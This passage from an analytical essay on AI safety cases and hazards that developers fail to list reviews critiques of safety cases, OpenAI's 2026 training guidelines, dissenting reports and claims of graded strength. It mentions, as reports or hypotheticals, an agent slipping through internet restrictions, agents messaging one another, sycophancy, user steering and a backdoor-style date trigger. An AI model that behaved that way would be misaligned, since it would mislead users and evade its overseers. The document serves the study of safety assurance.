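Lawmakers have adopted only parts of this idea. California lets developers decide most of what goes into a safety framework, so a company can leave unstated its assumption that its list of hazards is complete. The European Code requires a safety margin in case tests fail to reveal everything a model can do, which addresses one of the three assumptions but not the possibility of missing hazards.

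### Starting before the tests

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for AI by comparing them with aircraft safety. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions at every stage of development, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only part of the argument that it is safe. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a model is safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end of development.

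Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential framework with four categories of argument. In one category, the developer argues that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The evidence for that usually comes from tests, so it is weakest for hazards that nobody tested for. Feakins and colleagues also criticise another group for claiming that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and citing evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. They point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by their success in other industries. This justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

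The criticism matters for unlisted hazards because a design decision, such as not letting the assistant make payments, can remove hazards that nobody has named. But the aircraft comparison is limited, because engineers choose the parts of an engine and know what each one does, whereas nobody chooses all the abilities a model gets from training. Feakins and colleagues concede that it is unclear which hazardous events AI developers should identify, and that many of the quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for AI. They also give the example of training on people's ratings, which reduces harmful answers but may increase sycophancy, a side effect the risk owner might choose to accept. The team should therefore look for new hazards after every fix.

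Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk gathered throughout development, and that a case that does less is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Greenblatt's worry still seems right about the premise that the list of hazards is complete, because someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has little incentive to look for unlisted hazards.

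OpenAI has since tried to deal with both problems. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. In effect, OpenAI expects its more capable models to do things that its list doesn't cover.

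Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The people in charge of the training run have to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The dissenter has an incentive to find gaps, which the safety case's writer lacks, and could well be the person who names the forty-first hazard. But the dissenter is also a colleague who may have read the same catalogues, and so may miss the same hazards.

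Most of the safeguards in the guidelines address hazards that OpenAI already knows about. According to Bu, the monitoring system should reliably catch known types of misalignment. For anything else, OpenAI depends more on containing the model, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that an agent had slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions the week before. He isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried them out.

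The guidelines include one useful provision for unlisted hazards. If anyone discovers a problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan for pausing all the affected training, even if it had not predicted the problem. If this rule had been in force on 27 June, the agents' message board might have led staff to stop the evaluations, but they would still have had to recognise that it undermined the safety case. The rule might also not have applied, because the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

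By November, OpenAI had extended some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents from which they should be isolated. The company therefore now tests for such communication, which may or may not have been on its hazard list in July.

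This is still less than Barnett and Thiergart asked for. OpenAI's own executives hold the veto, and Bu reports that internal oversight bodies and auditors will have access to the safety cases, while the public will get the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Customers will therefore learn most about an unlisted hazard after it has caused a serious incident.

### Does the person who decides understand the report?

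A company can produce all these documents without anyone in charge understanding them. Barrett and colleagues worry about this because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the documents. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but an AI can now write one that looks coherent even if nobody understands the system.

They propose that whoever makes the decision should write a personal understanding statement, a small safety case for the claim that she understands enough to decide. It covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument for safety. She should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. For instance, an examiner might ask the head of the assistant's company what 299 test conversations would have shown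 if the assistant steered one user in ten thousand, and the right answer is that they would probably have shown no steering.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest that she treat unease as a clue to a defeater that nobody has put into words. OpenAI's expert testers felt such unease about GPT-4o when none of the company's own pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Under this method, the person approving the release would have had to write the unease down and try to find its cause.

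Another part of the method, based on the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, is to look for "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are strictly false but true enough for the decision at hand. For example, "Our hazard list is complete" might be true enough for a trial with a hundred volunteers and a spending limit, but not for a release to millions of people.

The method has had little testing. Barrett and colleagues tried it on the imaginary robot company, playing the roles themselves, and on the argument of a book that predicts superintelligent AI will kill everyone. They devised questions for decision-makers but have not yet tried them with any decision-makers.

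### Four sentences for the report

The team can't claim that no unlisted hazards exist. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety was probably infeasible, and ideally aimed to put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The team can make several more modest claims. To see what each one commits it to, suppose the team finishes its report before the reviewer's email arrives, and nobody has thought of the steering in Note A or the date trigger in Note B.

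| Sentence, from weakest to strongest | Evidence it needs | Steering (Note A) | Date trigger (Note B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested for the forty hazards listed here and draw no conclusion about others." | The list, and records of the tests | True even if the assistant steers users | True even if there is a trigger |
| "We also searched for other hazards in the ways described here, and we report every one we found." | Records of who searched, how and for how long, and of every hazard they set aside | True even if they missed the steering, but readers can see that nobody compared pairs of conversations | True even if they missed the trigger, but readers can see that no search was likely to find one |
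| "A serious hazard of the kinds described here is unlikely to be missing, because our search would probably have found it." | Success at finding similar planted faults, the overlap between independent reviewers, and a count of what earlier lists missed | Justified if the search found most planted biases that show up only in comparisons | Not justified, so the team must say that the sentence excludes hidden triggers |
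| "Any hazard we missed can do at most this much harm in this use." | Limits on access that don't depend on the cause of the harm, and thorough tests of those limits | With a hundred volunteers and a $50 limit each, at most $5,000 through the payment system | No harm from 2040 onwards, if the company withdraws every copy by 2032 |

The reviewer's email changes what an honest report has to contain. If the team still published only the weakest sentence, that sentence would be literally true, but readers would assume that nobody had thought of either hazard. For Note A, the team should report the test, its detection power of about 80%, and the chance of steering that remains after a clean result, about 1%. For Note B, it could write: "A reviewer suggested that the model might behave harmfully after a date in 2040. We have no evidence of this and no test likely to reveal it. We will withdraw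 the model by 2032."

The strongest claim may also become useless when more people use the system. A limit of $50 per user caps the total at $5,000 for a hundred volunteers, but at $500 million for ten million users. Before a general release, the team would have to find a much tighter limit or make a weaker claim.
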